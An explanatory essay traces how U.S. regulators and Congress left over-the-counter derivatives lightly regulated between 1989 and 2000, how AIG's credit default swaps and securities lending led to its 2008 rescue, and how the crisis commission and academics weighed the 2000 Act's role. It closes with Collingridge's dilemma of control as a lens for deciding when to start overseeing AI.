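# When to Start Overseeing a Technology That Looks Harmless: Over-the-Counter Derivatives and AI

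## How over-the-counter derivatives came to be left alone, 1989–2000

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency, the price of wheat or the financial health of a company that has issued bonds. Some derivatives trade on public exchanges. Others, called over-the-counter (OTC) derivatives, are private agreements between two parties. Between 1989 and 2000, regulators in the United States, and then Congress, chose to leave OTC derivatives lightly regulated. In 2008, some of these contracts helped turn a fall in American house prices into a worldwide financial crisis.

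After hearings and a formal study, officials publicly chose to leave over-the-counter derivatives alone. Many businesses used these instruments to protect themselves against swings in prices. Governments now face a similar decision about artificial intelligence, which most people also encounter in useful and harmless forms. The derivatives case can help them because anyone can now compare the testimony with what happened.

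### One swap, with numbers

The most common OTC derivative is the interest-rate swap. Suppose a manufacturer has borrowed $10 million from its bank at a rate that moves with the market, and fears that rates will rise. It signs a five-year swap with an investment firm. Each year, the manufacturer owes the firm 6 percent of $10 million, and the firm owes the manufacturer the current market rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 7 percent, the manufacturer owes $600,000 and the firm owes $700,000, so the firm pays only the $100,000 difference, which covers the manufacturer's loan interest above 6 percent. If the market rate is 5 percent, the manufacturer pays the firm $100,000, the same amount it saves on its loan interest. In either case, its borrowing costs $600,000 a year.

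The two firms never exchange the $10 million. It is the notional amount, the sum they use to calculate their payments. Mark Jickling, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, calls it "imaginary" in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* (2003). People usually quote the size of the derivatives market in notional amounts, so the totals run to trillions of dollars, though the money at risk is a small fraction of that.

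The investment firm has no loan to protect. It may expect rates to fall, or it may be a dealer that passes the risk on to someone else and keeps a fee. Both hedgers and speculators use derivatives, which let a speculator take a large position with little money. In Jickling's example of a corn contract, a trader puts down about $500 to control $11,000 worth of corn, so a rise of ten cents a bushel doubles the trader's money and a fall of ten cents wipes it out.

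The manufacturer now runs the risk that its counterparty, the firm on the other side of the contract, will not pay. If market rates settle at 7 percent with all five payments still to come, the manufacturer can expect $100,000 a year for five years, worth about $410,000 today, and it would lose that if the investment firm failed. So it may require the firm to hand over cash or securities as collateral, also called margin, and to add more if rates climb further. Collateral protects the side that is gaining on the contract, but it also obliges the losing side to find cash fast, often at a bad moment.

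Payments on a credit default swap, or CDS, depend on whether a borrower defaults rather than on an interest rate. A pension fund that owns $10 million of a company's bonds might pay a seller $100,000 a year for protection. If the company defaults and its bonds drop to 40 cents on the dollar, the seller pays the fund $6 million. The contract resembles insurance, except that the buyer need not own the bonds and the seller need not be an insurance company with reserves against claims. The seller collects small, steady fees for years and then may owe a very large sum all at once.

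The manufacturer could have bought much the same protection on an exchange. Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures markets, described such a choice to senators in *Concerning the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market* (1998). A firm in this position can sell a series of futures, which are standard contracts to buy or sell at a price fixed in advance. The exchange's clearing house stands between buyer and seller and covers a default by either, and the price is public. With a swap, the firm gets dates and amounts that fit its own loan, but it bears the risk that its counterparty will default.

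### Legal by permission

The law that might have covered swaps grew out of grain trading. In 1974 Congress created the CFTC and gave it exclusive authority, with some exceptions, over any contract "in the character of" a future, whether it was based on corn or an interest rate. Such contracts could legally trade only on an exchange the CFTC supervised. At the Treasury's request, Congress left out private dealing in foreign currency and government bonds, on the view that professionals ran those markets well enough by themselves.

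Swaps appeared in the 1980s. They did the same job as futures, but the CFTC did not try to regulate them. Jickling suggests some reasons: the dealers were big banks and securities firms, not the futures brokers the CFTC knew; bank supervisors may have welcomed a new source of income after years of poor lending results; and securities firms kept their swaps business in affiliates largely beyond the reach of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The CFTC's inaction created a legal risk. If swaps were futures, they were illegal, because they were not traded on an exchange. A judge could have declared trillions of dollars of contracts void, and any firm on the losing side of a swap had a motive to seek that ruling. One court did find that certain private contracts in Brent crude oil were futures.

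In July 1989 the CFTC tried to calm the worry with a policy statement. It could not yet exempt futures contracts from the exchange-trading rule, so it announced that most swaps, although they had elements of futures, were "not appropriately regulated as such", and that it would leave alone those that met certain conditions. The Futures Trading Practices Act of 1992 let the CFTC exempt contracts from the law, with or without conditions, when it judged this to be in the public interest, but did not settle whether swaps were futures. In January 1993 the CFTC used the new power to exempt individually negotiated swaps between institutions, companies, governments and very wealthy people, and backdated the exemption to 1974. It kept its authority to prosecute fraud and manipulation. A CFTC study ordered by Congress concluded the same year that the market needed no fundamental change in regulation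 at that time.

From 1993, swaps were legal under an exemption that the CFTC had granted and could change. The other regulators at first treated this as a safeguard. The heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC make up the President's Working Group on Financial Markets. In July 1994, during a year of heavy and well-publicized losses on derivatives, the Working Group assured Congress in writing that the CFTC's authority to put new conditions on its exemptions "can always be drawn upon". Less than four years later, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC were disputing that this authority covered swaps at all.

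*From Bombs to Boons* (2020), by the political scientist Erin Lockwood, traces how regulators went from seeing OTC derivatives as a danger to seeing them as a benefit. The official record supports this account in one respect. In 1994, regulators discussed the hazards of the contracts themselves. By 1998, the hazard most of them named first was legal uncertainty, which they blamed on another regulator.

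### The concept release of May 1998

The quarrel grew out of a smaller dispute between the SEC and the CFTC. In December 1997 the SEC proposed lighter rules for securities firms that dealt in derivatives, and in February 1998 the CFTC objected that some of the contracts involved might fall under its own exclusive authority. This alarmed dealers in swaps on shares and corporate debt. In the early 1980s Congress had written into law an agreement between the two agencies that banned futures on most individual securities, and the CFTC had no power to grant exemptions from the ban. So if a credit default swap on a company's bonds counted as a future, it was illegal, and only Congress could make it legal.

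On May 7, 1998, the CFTC published *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a concept release, which is a document an agency uses to collect views before deciding whether to propose rules. The agency asked who should be allowed to use the exemption, whether swaps might go through clearing houses, and whether dealers should register, hold minimum capital, keep records and report their trades. It also asked whether the industry could police itself, and gave the public 60 days to answer. The release changed no rule, and the CFTC promised that any new restriction would go through another round of public comment and apply only to future contracts. The agency wrote that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and invited evidence for loosening the exemption as well as for tightening it. In the CFTC's press release (1998), Born said the agency was acting because the market had changed substantially since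 the last rules. By then the industry estimated the market's size at over $28 trillion in notional amount.

Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary, Alan Greenspan, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Arthur Levitt, the chairman of the SEC, objected the same day. In a joint statement (Treasury Department, 1998), they expressed "grave concerns", questioned whether the CFTC had jurisdiction, and raised the possibility of legislation to settle the contracts' legal status. They did not address any of the questions in the release. Greenspan also told CNBC that day that the OTC market had grown during a period of unusual prosperity, and that nobody would know how vulnerable it was "until we have it really tested. And eventually that's going to happen."

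A draft bill followed on June 5. It would have stopped the CFTC from issuing new rules on swaps until Congress next renewed the agency's authorization, given some legal protection to swaps on securities, and ordered the Working Group to study the market and report within a year. On July 24 Born wrote to the House Agriculture Committee that the CFTC would propose no new rules on swaps before Congress reconvened in 1999, except in an emergency. Six days later Born and the bill's supporters put their arguments to the Senate Agriculture Committee.

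### The two cases, as people argued them in 1998

Lawrence Summers, Rubin's deputy, gave the fullest version of the objection in *Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry*. He conceded that the CFTC's questions were legitimate but argued that they did damage because they came from an agency with power over futures. To consider regulating swaps, the CFTC had to suppose that many swaps were futures, and if they were, those based on company shares and bonds could be unenforceable. For ten years the market had grown on an understanding that nobody would press the question of whether swaps were futures, and the CFTC had now done so.

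The second argument was about foreign competition. Summers reminded the senators that small quirks of national regulation had moved whole markets before, as when dollar lending grew up in Europe in the early 1960s, and said that dealers were already shifting business abroad. Reportedly, a software company had chosen Britain over the United States, and some dealers had pulled back from selling tailored contracts to farm businesses. The bank regulator OCC (1998) had told a House panel that the release "invites uncertainty" and that a change in regulation might drive business out of the country.

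Levitt (1998), in *Concerning the Regulation of the Over-the-Counter Derivatives Market and Hybrid Instruments*, also objected on separation-of-powers grounds. Congress had authorized the CFTC to exempt swaps from a law, but he argued that this did not let the agency build a new regulatory system by attaching conditions to the exemption. Greenspan (1998), in *The Commodity Exchange Act and OTC derivatives*, went furthest, calling regulation of private contracts between professionals "unnecessary" beyond ordinary supervision of the dealers. He expected derivatives losses to "mushroom" in the next serious downturn but did not think this cast doubt on the market's underlying stability. Summers put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted more regulation.

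Born answered that the swap market had changed greatly since the CFTC exempted it in 1993. Volume had grown enormously, less sophisticated users had come in, and contracts that were supposed to be individually tailored had become standardized. The London Clearing House had also asked for permission to clear swaps, which the exemption did not allow. Jickling later judged that by 2000 the swap market met only one of the exemption's four conditions. The market was also opaque. To estimate its size, Born had to rely on a survey by the dealers' own trade association, which covered only its members and only a few kinds of contract. The CFTC needed more information to know whether there was a problem, so its release was a list of questions.

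Born also argued that the draft bill would restrict the one agency with authority over part of the market, in the middle of the Asian financial crisis, while leaving the SEC and the Treasury's own bureaus free to keep writing derivatives rules. Read literally, it might even block fraud cases like the one the CFTC had brought against an affiliate of Bankers Trust, a large dealer. It would also give the study to a Working Group that had no staff or budget. In March Rubin had written on the group's behalf that it would not undertake a much narrower study of how dealers sold derivatives, because each agency should act within its own authority. Born pointed out that the CFTC had then acted within its own authority.

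Born had the stronger case on whether the release had done harm. Summers offered reports from market participants, several of them second-hand. Born said that the CFTC's staff had watched the market and seen no disruption, and that officials from the three other agencies had been unable to cite any to a House committee the week before. The legal argument against the release was stronger. Jickling (2003), in *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, finds that a plain reading of the old law did cover swaps. This supported Born's claim to jurisdiction, but it also made the dealers' fear reasonable, because the stronger the CFTC's legal case was, the more contracts depended on its exemption. That risk dated from the 1980s, though, and Born's questions had only drawn attention to it.

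### Freeze, report and statute

In late September 1998 the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed and needed a $3.5 billion rescue (CNNfn, *Fed chief defends bailout*, 1998). Congress still went ahead with the restraint on the CFTC. That autumn, in a large spending act, it limited the agency's power to make rules on swaps until March 30, 1999 and froze the legal status of existing contracts. The chairmen of the two agriculture committees had already asked the Working Group for the study. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Senate committee, later told a hearing that the request was meant to give the markets certainty, and he listed the Russian default, the hedge fund's near collapse and the CFTC's hints that it might regulate on its own as the background (Senate Committee on Agriculture, Nutrition, and Forestry, *President's Working Group Report of OTC Derivatives*, 2000).

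When the Working Group reported in November 1999, William Rainer had replaced Born at the CFTC and Summers had become Treasury secretary. The four agency heads were unanimous. Two weeks earlier, John Williams had written to a member of the White House Council of Economic Advisers that nearly all the differences between agencies had been "resolved or smoothed over" (*PWGFM Report on OTC Derivatives*, 1999).

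In the group's report, *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the four heads recommended that Congress exclude swaps between sophisticated parties from the futures law, chiefly because those parties could look after themselves and the markets were hard to manipulate. They also recommended excluding electronic trading systems for the same parties and legalizing clearing houses for swaps, under a federal regulator. The exclusion would not cover swaps on goods in finite supply, such as farm products, metals and oil, where traders had cornered markets before.

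The group made two other recommendations that had less to do with deregulation. The first was that no party should be able to escape a contract merely because the contract failed to meet the terms of an exemption. Enacted alone, that clause would have removed much of the danger Summers described in 1998 without changing the CFTC's authority. The second, repeated from the group's report on hedge funds, was that regulators should learn more about the risks in dealers' unregulated affiliates. Greenspan declined to endorse it but did not block it. The group also acknowledged that regulation might become necessary later, and Williams observed that it had left open who would regulate.

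At Lugar's hearing in February 2000, Tom Harkin, the committee's senior Democrat, supported legislation but warned that Congress would be responsible for the consequences and should guard above all against "systemic risks to the broader financial system that could come back to haunt us". Lugar estimated that the committee had perhaps three months to act before the election got in the way.

The House passed a version of the bill in October 2000, but the Senate never voted on its own. Committees, regulators and the executive branch then negotiated a final text, which appeared on December 14. It became law a week later as the Commodity Futures Modernization Act (the 2000 Act), part of an omnibus spending act. The 2000 Act mostly followed the Working Group's recommendations. It excluded derivatives on financial products from CFTC regulation when the parties were institutions, businesses or people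 with more than $10 million in assets, and it let electronic trading systems and clearing houses develop.

The 2000 Act departed from the Working Group's advice mainly on energy. It created a category of "exempt commodities", which covered everything neither financial nor agricultural, in practice oil, gas, electricity and metals. Large parties could trade derivatives on these privately, or among commercial firms on an electronic platform, with little oversight beyond the rules against fraud and manipulation. Rainer had objected in September, in a letter that the New York congresswoman Carolyn Maloney read into the record in *Urging Leadership to Give H.R. 4541 Full Hearing* (2000). He wrote that the exemptions went against the Working Group's advice and that nobody had produced enough evidence for them. Nearly every dealer in financial derivatives belonged to a group under some federal supervision,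 but most energy traders did not. The four agencies had spent nearly a year studying financial derivatives, and nobody had studied energy as closely. The provision became known as the Enron loophole, after the company that had pioneered private energy trading and ran its own electronic market. *The Enron Loophole* (Jickling, 2008) records that Congress partly closed it in May 2008, for electronic platforms whose prices influenced the wider market, but left private energy swaps alone.

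Energy drew the attention, but one estimate in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 107-897*, from 2002, put energy and metals together at no more than about 2 percent of the OTC market. Credit default swaps, by contrast, fell within the exclusion the Working Group had recommended, which expressly included swaps on corporate securities. All four agencies had agreed to this, and Congress enacted that part largely unchanged. The 2000 Act also fell short of the group's advice by placing no duty on unregulated dealers to disclose their positions.

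The insurer American International Group had sold credit default swaps on mortgage-backed securities. In September 2008 it could not meet its counterparties' demands for collateral, and the Federal Reserve lent it $85 billion to keep it from failing. No regulator had a full account of who had sold such swaps, to whom, or in what amounts.

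## What followed, and how far the decision was to blame

The case against the 2000 Act rests mainly on American International Group (AIG), an insurer with about $1 trillion in assets. AIG sold credit default swaps through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, which traded from London. The CFTC published its concept release in 1998, the same year that the subsidiary wrote its first swap, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Credit rating woes sent AIG spiraling*. Ten years later, these swaps had helped bring the whole group close to bankruptcy. A rule proposed in 1998 would have prevented this only if it had covered the part of the business that failed.

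### How a swap can ruin its seller

From 2003 AIG sold protection on collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. To make a CDO, a bank pools mortgage-backed securities and other debts and sells claims on the pool in layers, called tranches. When borrowers stop paying, holders of the junior tranches lose money first, and holders of the senior tranches lose nothing until the tranches below theirs are wiped out. AIG insured senior tranches, and its managers believed no plausible fall in house prices could cause losses on them.

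AIG had to pay if a CDO defaulted. Most of the contracts also required it to hand over collateral well before any default if the CDO's market price fell far enough, and many required more collateral if a rating agency lowered AIG's own credit rating. In a simplified example with invented prices, a bank owns $100 million of a senior tranche and pays a seller $120,000 a year to insure it. While the seller keeps a high credit rating, it owes collateral only for any fall in price beyond the first 4 percent.

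| Event | Market value of the tranche | New cash due | Total collateral handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two sides sign | $100 million | none | none |
| The price slips | $97 million | none | none |
| House prices slump | $90 million | $6 million | $6 million |
| An agency cuts the seller's rating, which ends the 4 percent allowance | $90 million | $4 million | $10 million |
| The price falls again | $70 million | $20 million | $30 million |

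The tranche in this example has not defaulted and may yet pay in full, in which case the bank will return the $30 million. But over five years the seller has collected only $600,000 in fees, and it now needs fifty times that sum in cash. The rating cut costs it $4 million on a day when the tranche has not lost any value. Each call also makes further calls more likely, because a company paying out this much cash is more likely to be downgraded again. A seller with 780 such contracts would have insured $78 billion of CDOs and would owe $23.4 billion in collateral.

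### AIG's figures

AIG's actual book contained about that much CDO protection. Using the company's filings, McDonald and Paulson (2015) find in *AIG in Hindsight* that it had sold credit default swaps with a notional amount of $527 billion by the end of 2007. European banks had bought $379 billion of these swaps to reduce the capital their regulators required, and AIG lost only about 0.1 percent of that sum on them in 2008. Another $78 billion of the swaps were on CDOs backed by mixed debts, many of them mortgages. These made up 15 percent of the book but caused 98 percent of its losses in 2007.

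AIG's own staff saw part of the danger. Lewis (2010), who ran risk management for the group, testified that his department became concerned in late 2005 about aggressive lending and an overheated housing market. Financial Products had reached the same view and decided to stop selling protection on subprime mortgages. It kept the swaps it had already sold because it judged that the senior tranches were safe and were backed by older loans. Some of the CDOs were riskier than it thought, because their managers could replace old mortgages with new ones, including the especially bad loans of 2006 and 2007.

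In August 2007 AIG told investors that it could not see itself losing even a dollar on the swaps. ProPublica's *AIG's Downward Spiral* reports that Goldman Sachs, one of the largest buyers, was already demanding collateral. In late October Goldman asked for another $3 billion, and AIG agreed to post half. The CDOs hardly traded, so neither side could point to a market price. That same month an accounting executive at Financial Products resigned. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, had told him he was being kept out of valuing the swaps because Cassano feared the executive would "pollute the process".

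McDonald and Paulson give the collateral that all buyers together demanded on the CDO swaps, and what AIG had handed over.

| Date in 2008 | Demanded | Handed over | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 30 | $15.8 billion | $13.2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| September 12 | $23.4 billion | $18.9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| September 15 | $32.0 billion | $19.6 billion | $12.4 billion |
| September 16 | $33.9 billion | $22.4 billion | $11.4 billion |

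The jump on September 15 came from the rating clauses. All three big agencies downgraded AIG that day, and collateral demands rose by $8.6 billion. The French bank Société Générale more than doubled its call, from $4.3 billion to $9.8 billion. Its contracts had allowed a fall of 8 percent before AIG owed any collateral, twice Goldman's allowance, so it could claim more when the downgrades reduced that allowance. AIG had told investors in August that such downgrades could bring collateral calls of more than $14 billion, as ThinkAdvisor's *What AIG Said About Ratings In Its Last 10-Q* (2008) pointed out the day after the downgrades.

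A second AIG business, unrelated to swaps, was failing in the same weeks. AIG's life insurance companies lent out bonds they owned and took cash as security. Lenders usually keep such cash in safe, short-term investments, because borrowers can return the bonds and ask for their money back at short notice. AIG put 65 percent of it into assets that depended on home prices and on debtors repaying what they owed. On September 15 alone it had to return $5.2 billion. The lending business lost about $21 billion in 2008, compared with $28.6 billion on the swaps. Without the capital the rescue added, eight of AIG's eleven largest life insurers in the lending program would have ended the year with negative regulatory capital.

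The Federal Reserve's first loan, of $85 billion, came on September 16. Federal commitments eventually reached about $182.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2017). At least $58 billion of the aid went to repair the damage from securities lending. The buyers of the CDO swaps received about $17.7 billion in further collateral, and a company that the New York Fed set up to buy the CDOs then paid them $26.8 billion.

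The government recovered its money. When the Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012, it put the combined gain for itself and the Federal Reserve at $22.7 billion, though that sum takes no account of the risk taxpayers had carried. Despite this recovery, AIG had made a bad bet as well as run short of cash. Its managers had said all along that the CDOs were good and had fallen in price only because the market panicked. McDonald and Paulson followed the CDOs that AIG had insured up to October 2014 and found that 59 percent had suffered write-downs, which came to 12 percent of the original value of the whole group.

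### Lehman's contracts

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on the day of AIG's downgrades. It had bought real estate and property-backed securities worth more than four times its equity, and it relied on short-term loans. Derivatives did not cause its failure, but they made the consequences harder for anyone else to judge. Lehman was party to more than 900,000 derivatives contracts. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up in 2009 to investigate the crisis, reported that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York was still asking for information about the exposures from these contracts a month before the bankruptcy.

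Each of Lehman's counterparties knew its own position but not anyone else's. The Congressional Research Service's *Derivatives Regulation and Legislation Through the 111th Congress* concludes that this lack of information appears to have worsened fears about losses and made banks less willing to lend. Nor could other firms have known at the time how much an AIG default would hurt the banks exposed to it. McDonald and Paulson estimate that none of the six most exposed banks would have lost more than 10 percent of its equity on the collateral AIG still owed. But if those six banks had restored their balance sheets by selling assets, they would have had to sell about $312 billion into a falling market.

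The measurable damage from Lehman's failure came mostly through its ordinary debt, not its derivatives. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money market fund that savers treated almost like a bank account, held some of that debt and could no longer repay its investors in full. Within a week investors pulled $300 billion out of similar funds, and companies that depended on them for short-term loans had to turn to their banks. Peter Wallison, a member of the commission who dissented from its report, wrote that it had found no sign that Lehman's unpaid derivatives caused significant losses at any other firm. On the evidence the commission gathered, Lehman's derivatives spread fear more than losses. Fear was enough to stop banks from lending to each other, so Wallison's point reduces the blame on derivatives but doesn't remove it.

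### Four verdicts from one commission

The commission reported in January 2011. Its six Democratic appointees signed the report and its four Republican appointees dissented, three jointly and Wallison separately. The majority concluded that derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis and called the 2000 law "a key turning point".

The majority argued that credit default swaps fed the housing boom, because investors bought mortgage securities more readily when a highly rated company like AIG would insure them. It also blamed synthetic CDOs. These contain no mortgages, only swaps whose payments follow those of real mortgage securities, so any number of investors could bet on the same loans. By the commission's count, which Born (2011) repeats with approval in *Foreword*, Goldman Sachs alone created more than $70 billion of them. When house prices fell, one bad loan could cause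 losses for several investors. Finally, the majority held that AIG's near failure, and the large number of contracts nobody could see, turned losses into panic. Born was a member of the commission and voted for the report, so she writes as a participant whose view events had supported.

Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas (2011), in *Dissenting Statement*, accepted much of the story about AIG but rejected the conclusion about derivatives. They listed ten essential causes of the crisis, beginning with cheap money from abroad and a credit bubble in the US and Europe. They distinguished contagion, in which one firm's failure brings down those it owes, from a common shock, in which many firms fail because they all made the same bad investment. They compared the first to flu and the second to food poisoning. AIG threatened contagion because of its swaps, while most other firms had lost too much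 on housing.

Their best evidence was that banks also failed or needed rescue abroad, in countries including Britain, Germany, Spain, Ireland and Iceland, some of which had stricter rules than the United States. Hennessey and colleagues therefore doubted any explanation that depended on something specific to American law. They also held that derivatives unrelated to credit, the interest-rate swaps and currency contracts that made up most of the market, did not contribute meaningfully. Douglas Holtz-Eakin told the House Financial Services Committee in February 2011 that "only a handful of derivatives" had been involved.

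That seems right about the instruments, since most of those the CFTC asked about in 1998 kept working. But the foreign comparison is weaker evidence about the 2000 Act than it looks. It shows that a banking crisis could have happened without the Act, but not that AIG would have been in danger without it. The three dissenters blamed AIG's failure in part on ineffective regulation and supervision.

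Wallison (2011), in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Dissenting Statement*, argued that federal housing policy was the single necessary cause of the crisis. By his count, about half of American mortgages, some 27 million loans, were subprime or otherwise likely to fail when the housing bubble burst. He blamed the policy for these loans and argued that the crisis would not have happened without them. He called AIG "an outlier" and said that blaming credit default swaps because one company managed them badly was like blaming lending whenever a bank fails.

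The majority had examined housing policy and disagreed with Wallison. It found that loans owned or guaranteed by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies at the center of his account, went bad far less often than comparable loans that Wall Street had packaged. Hennessey and colleagues also thought housing policy could not fully explain the crisis, since house prices had soared in several countries without the same policy. Wallison is correct that no company other than AIG is known to have failed because of its credit default swaps. But financial regulation exists to prevent rare events of this kind, in which a single seller is so large that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve are frightened into rescuing it.

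### Stulz and Stout

Two academics outside the commission disagreed on the narrower question of swaps and the law. The economist René Stulz argued in 2010 that credit default swaps did not cause the dramatic events of the crisis, and that the losses came from mortgages and the securities built on them. The swap market worked well through much of the first year of the crisis, and dealers settled the swaps written on Lehman itself without a major failure. Stulz saw both costs and benefits in moving such trading onto exchanges, and warned that abolishing the private market could leave society worse off.

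Michel (2015), in *Fixing the Dodd–Frank Derivatives Mess*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes a related argument further. Michel writes that a credit default swap creates no new risk because it only moves an existing risk to somebody more willing to bear it. If an airline may fail to pay its fuel supplier, a swap changes who bears the loss but doesn't make the airline more likely to fail. On this view, only the underlying loans could have caused the crisis.

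The reasoning holds for a single contract whose seller can pay. But AIG's swaps moved housing risk from many banks, each with some capital against losses, to one company that had set none aside for it. The total risk in the mortgages stayed the same, while the danger to the financial system grew. Synthetic CDOs raise a further difficulty because their swaps create new bets instead of transferring existing losses. Hennessey and colleagues observe that these bets cancel out across all investors, but a hedge fund's gain does not restore the capital of a bank that lost the same amount. They also list these bets among the ways firms increased their exposure to housing.

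Lynn Stout, a law professor, made the case against the 2000 Act in 2011. She argued that American law had long restrained private speculation in two ways. Courts would not enforce a bet on prices unless at least one party was protecting itself against a real loss, and the futures statutes kept speculative trading on exchanges. Congress and the regulators loosened these limits through the 1980s and 1990s, and the 2000 Act removed what remained, overriding state gambling laws along with the federal rule. On her account, speculative trading outside the exchanges became fully legal for the first time, the market grew very quickly, and the failures of 2008 followed. The campaign group Better Markets (2025) still argues much the same, describing the Act as the legal foundation of the crisis.

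Stout's argument explains the role of synthetic CDOs in 2008 better than it explains AIG's. The old rule would have severely restricted synthetic CDOs, since often neither side owned the mortgages. But many of AIG's customers held the CDOs they were insuring, or another position that the swap protected, so their contracts would have counted as hedges and a court could have enforced them under the old rule. AIG's fault was to sell far more insurance than it could pay out on, which a ban on gambling does not address.

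### Would AIG have behaved differently without the Act?

Gary Gensler, who worked at the Treasury when Congress passed the 2000 Act, chaired the CFTC by 2010. In *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, Gensler (2010) described the Act as confirming existing practice. Swaps had been exempt since 1993, and as far as he knew, no major country had regulated them directly in nearly thirty years. If this is the whole story, little would have been different without the Act.

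That explains most of what happened with interest-rate swaps. Credit default swaps were different, because the CFTC's exemption could not protect them and their legality stayed in doubt until the Act passed in 2000. The Act therefore did the most for the type of contract that later sank AIG. It is hard to say how much the doubt had restrained the market. Dealers and AIG were already trading these swaps in the 1990s, but a company may hesitate to write $78 billion of contracts that a court might throw out.

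The Act also took away the CFTC's power to add conditions to its exemption. For that power to make a difference, someone would have had to use it between 1999 and 2005, and the record gives little reason to expect that. The best comparison is with the Federal Reserve, which a 1994 law allowed to set lending standards for every mortgage lender. The Fed did very little, although its staff and outside groups had reported abuses. Its general counsel, Scott Alvarez, told the commission that the prevailing view was that markets should police themselves "unless there already is an identified problem". By late 1999, Born's successor at the CFTC had joined the other agency heads in asking Congress to remove swaps from the CFTC's jurisdiction.

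The majority wrote that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". Critics can fairly quote this against the majority's account of the Act, although the examples that follow it concern Citigroup, the investment banks and mortgage securities. None concerns private derivatives, where the majority thought Congress had removed regulators' power.

For AIG, the better evidence is that the company had a federal supervisor. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings banks, was responsible for the whole group, including Financial Products. According to the commission's findings, reprinted in Insurance Journal (2011), the agency lacked the capability to supervise a company of AIG's size and complexity, did not recognize the risk in the swaps, and did not understand that it was supposed to oversee the subsidiary. AIG had contributed to this by choosing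 a weak regulator. Giving the same agency more legal authority over derivatives would probably have achieved nothing.

The commission said that the Act prevented state insurance regulators from treating credit default swaps as insurance. It said that if they had, AIG would have needed reserves against claims, could not have signed contracts that required it to post collateral, and could not have sold protection to speculators. Any one of these rules would have changed the outcome. But the states had not been eager to intervene. In June 2000, six months before the Act, New York's insurance department had concluded that a swap was not an insurance contract if it paid out whether or not the buyer had suffered a loss. Ambac and MBIA, bond insurers that the states did regulate, also sold protection on CDOs and suffered heavy losses. State regulators also already supervised the life insurers whose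 bonds AIG was lending out.

### Which ideas of 1998 would have reached AIG

The concept release asked about several possible rules, some of which would have affected AIG much more than others. Neither limits on who could trade nor rules against fraud in selling to unsophisticated buyers would have made a difference, since AIG and its customers were large professional firms that every proposal allowed to trade.

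A clearing house would have demanded margin from AIG, a deposit at the start and more cash as prices moved, and it would have noticed one member taking the same side of every trade. But it can only clear contracts it can price, and Michel notes that many of AIG's swaps were too specialized to clear. Gensler passed on a bank chief's estimate that 75 to 80 percent of the private market was standard enough to clear, but that share still leaves out the swaps on CDOs. Those swaps would have escaped both a rule that allowed clearing, as the 2000 Act did, and a rule that required it only for standard contracts.

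A minimum capital requirement for dealers would have constrained AIG if it had been high enough. But rating agencies gave the CDOs their top grades, and Hennessey and colleagues point out that capital rules at the time, in America and abroad, favored highly rated debt. A regulator writing a capital rule in 1999 would very likely have used the same ratings and required AIG to hold almost no capital.

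Requiring margin on contracts that stayed outside a clearing house, on the terms that futures exchanges already imposed, would have addressed the problem most directly. McDonald and Paulson observe that when a seller has lost money on a swap but not yet handed over the cash, the buyer is in effect lending it the difference. Most of AIG's contracts let these loans build up, then made many of them repayable on the day of a downgrade. If they had required collateral from the first dollar of loss, as four of its contracts with the bank RBS did, the collateral calls would have been spread over 2007 and a downgrade would not have triggered any. A deposit at signing would have made it expensive for AIG to write $78 billion of protection. AIG and its buyers would still have disputed what the CDOs were worth.

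Trade reporting was the mildest of the ideas and might have done some good. AIG's annual report for 2006 gave a total of $483.6 billion in credit default swaps without a breakdown, and the company first disclosed the swaps on CDOs in August 2007. A regulator with reports from dealers could have seen two years earlier that a single seller had promised 21 buyers protection against the same slump. But it would also have had to believe that such a slump could hurt the senior tranches, and few people did in 2005. The New York Fed listed the rating clauses and the securities lending among AIG's problems in August 2008, a month before the rescue, which was too late to do much about either.

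The release came early enough for any resulting rules to cover AIG's swaps on CDOs. The CFTC had promised that new rules would cover only contracts made after they took effect, but AIG did not start selling those swaps until 2003. The rules' limited reach would have been the problem. Financial Products did much of its business in London, and the CFTC could not lawfully license credit default swaps on securities, so it could hardly have written rules for them. To bind AIG, Congress would have had to pass a different statute in 2000, one that required margin or at least reporting from every large seller of swaps, including those owned by insurers. Nobody introduced such a bill. The fairest criticism of the 2000 Act is that Congress, while already legislating on swaps, gave the market the legal certainty it wanted without requiring any information in return.

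### What the officials said afterwards

Several of the people who had opposed Born came to think they had been wrong, though they conceded different things. Alan Greenspan told a House committee in October 2008 that he had made a mistake in presuming that banks' self-interest would lead them to protect their shareholders. He accepted that credit default swaps had serious problems but maintained that the rest of the derivatives market was working well. The Republican dissenters took a similar position two years later. In a 2009 PBS documentary about Born, Arthur Levitt said he regretted not having known her better in Washington and that he could have made a difference.

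Gensler, who had been at the Treasury then, testified that "we should have done more at that time". Bill Clinton, who had signed the 2000 Act, told ABC in April 2010 that his advisers had been wrong about derivatives and he had been wrong to take their advice. They had reasoned that only a few rich and sophisticated investors would buy these contracts, and that they needed no protection. Clinton now thought his advisers had missed the main danger, because so much money was involved that a few investors' losses could harm everyone else.

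## Weighing early action against waiting

The officials who argued over swaps in 1998 faced a problem that David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, had described in general terms in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily, but they do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). In Collingridge's example, a government in 1908 could have changed the design or use of cars without much trouble, but nobody could have foreseen air pollution from millions of them.

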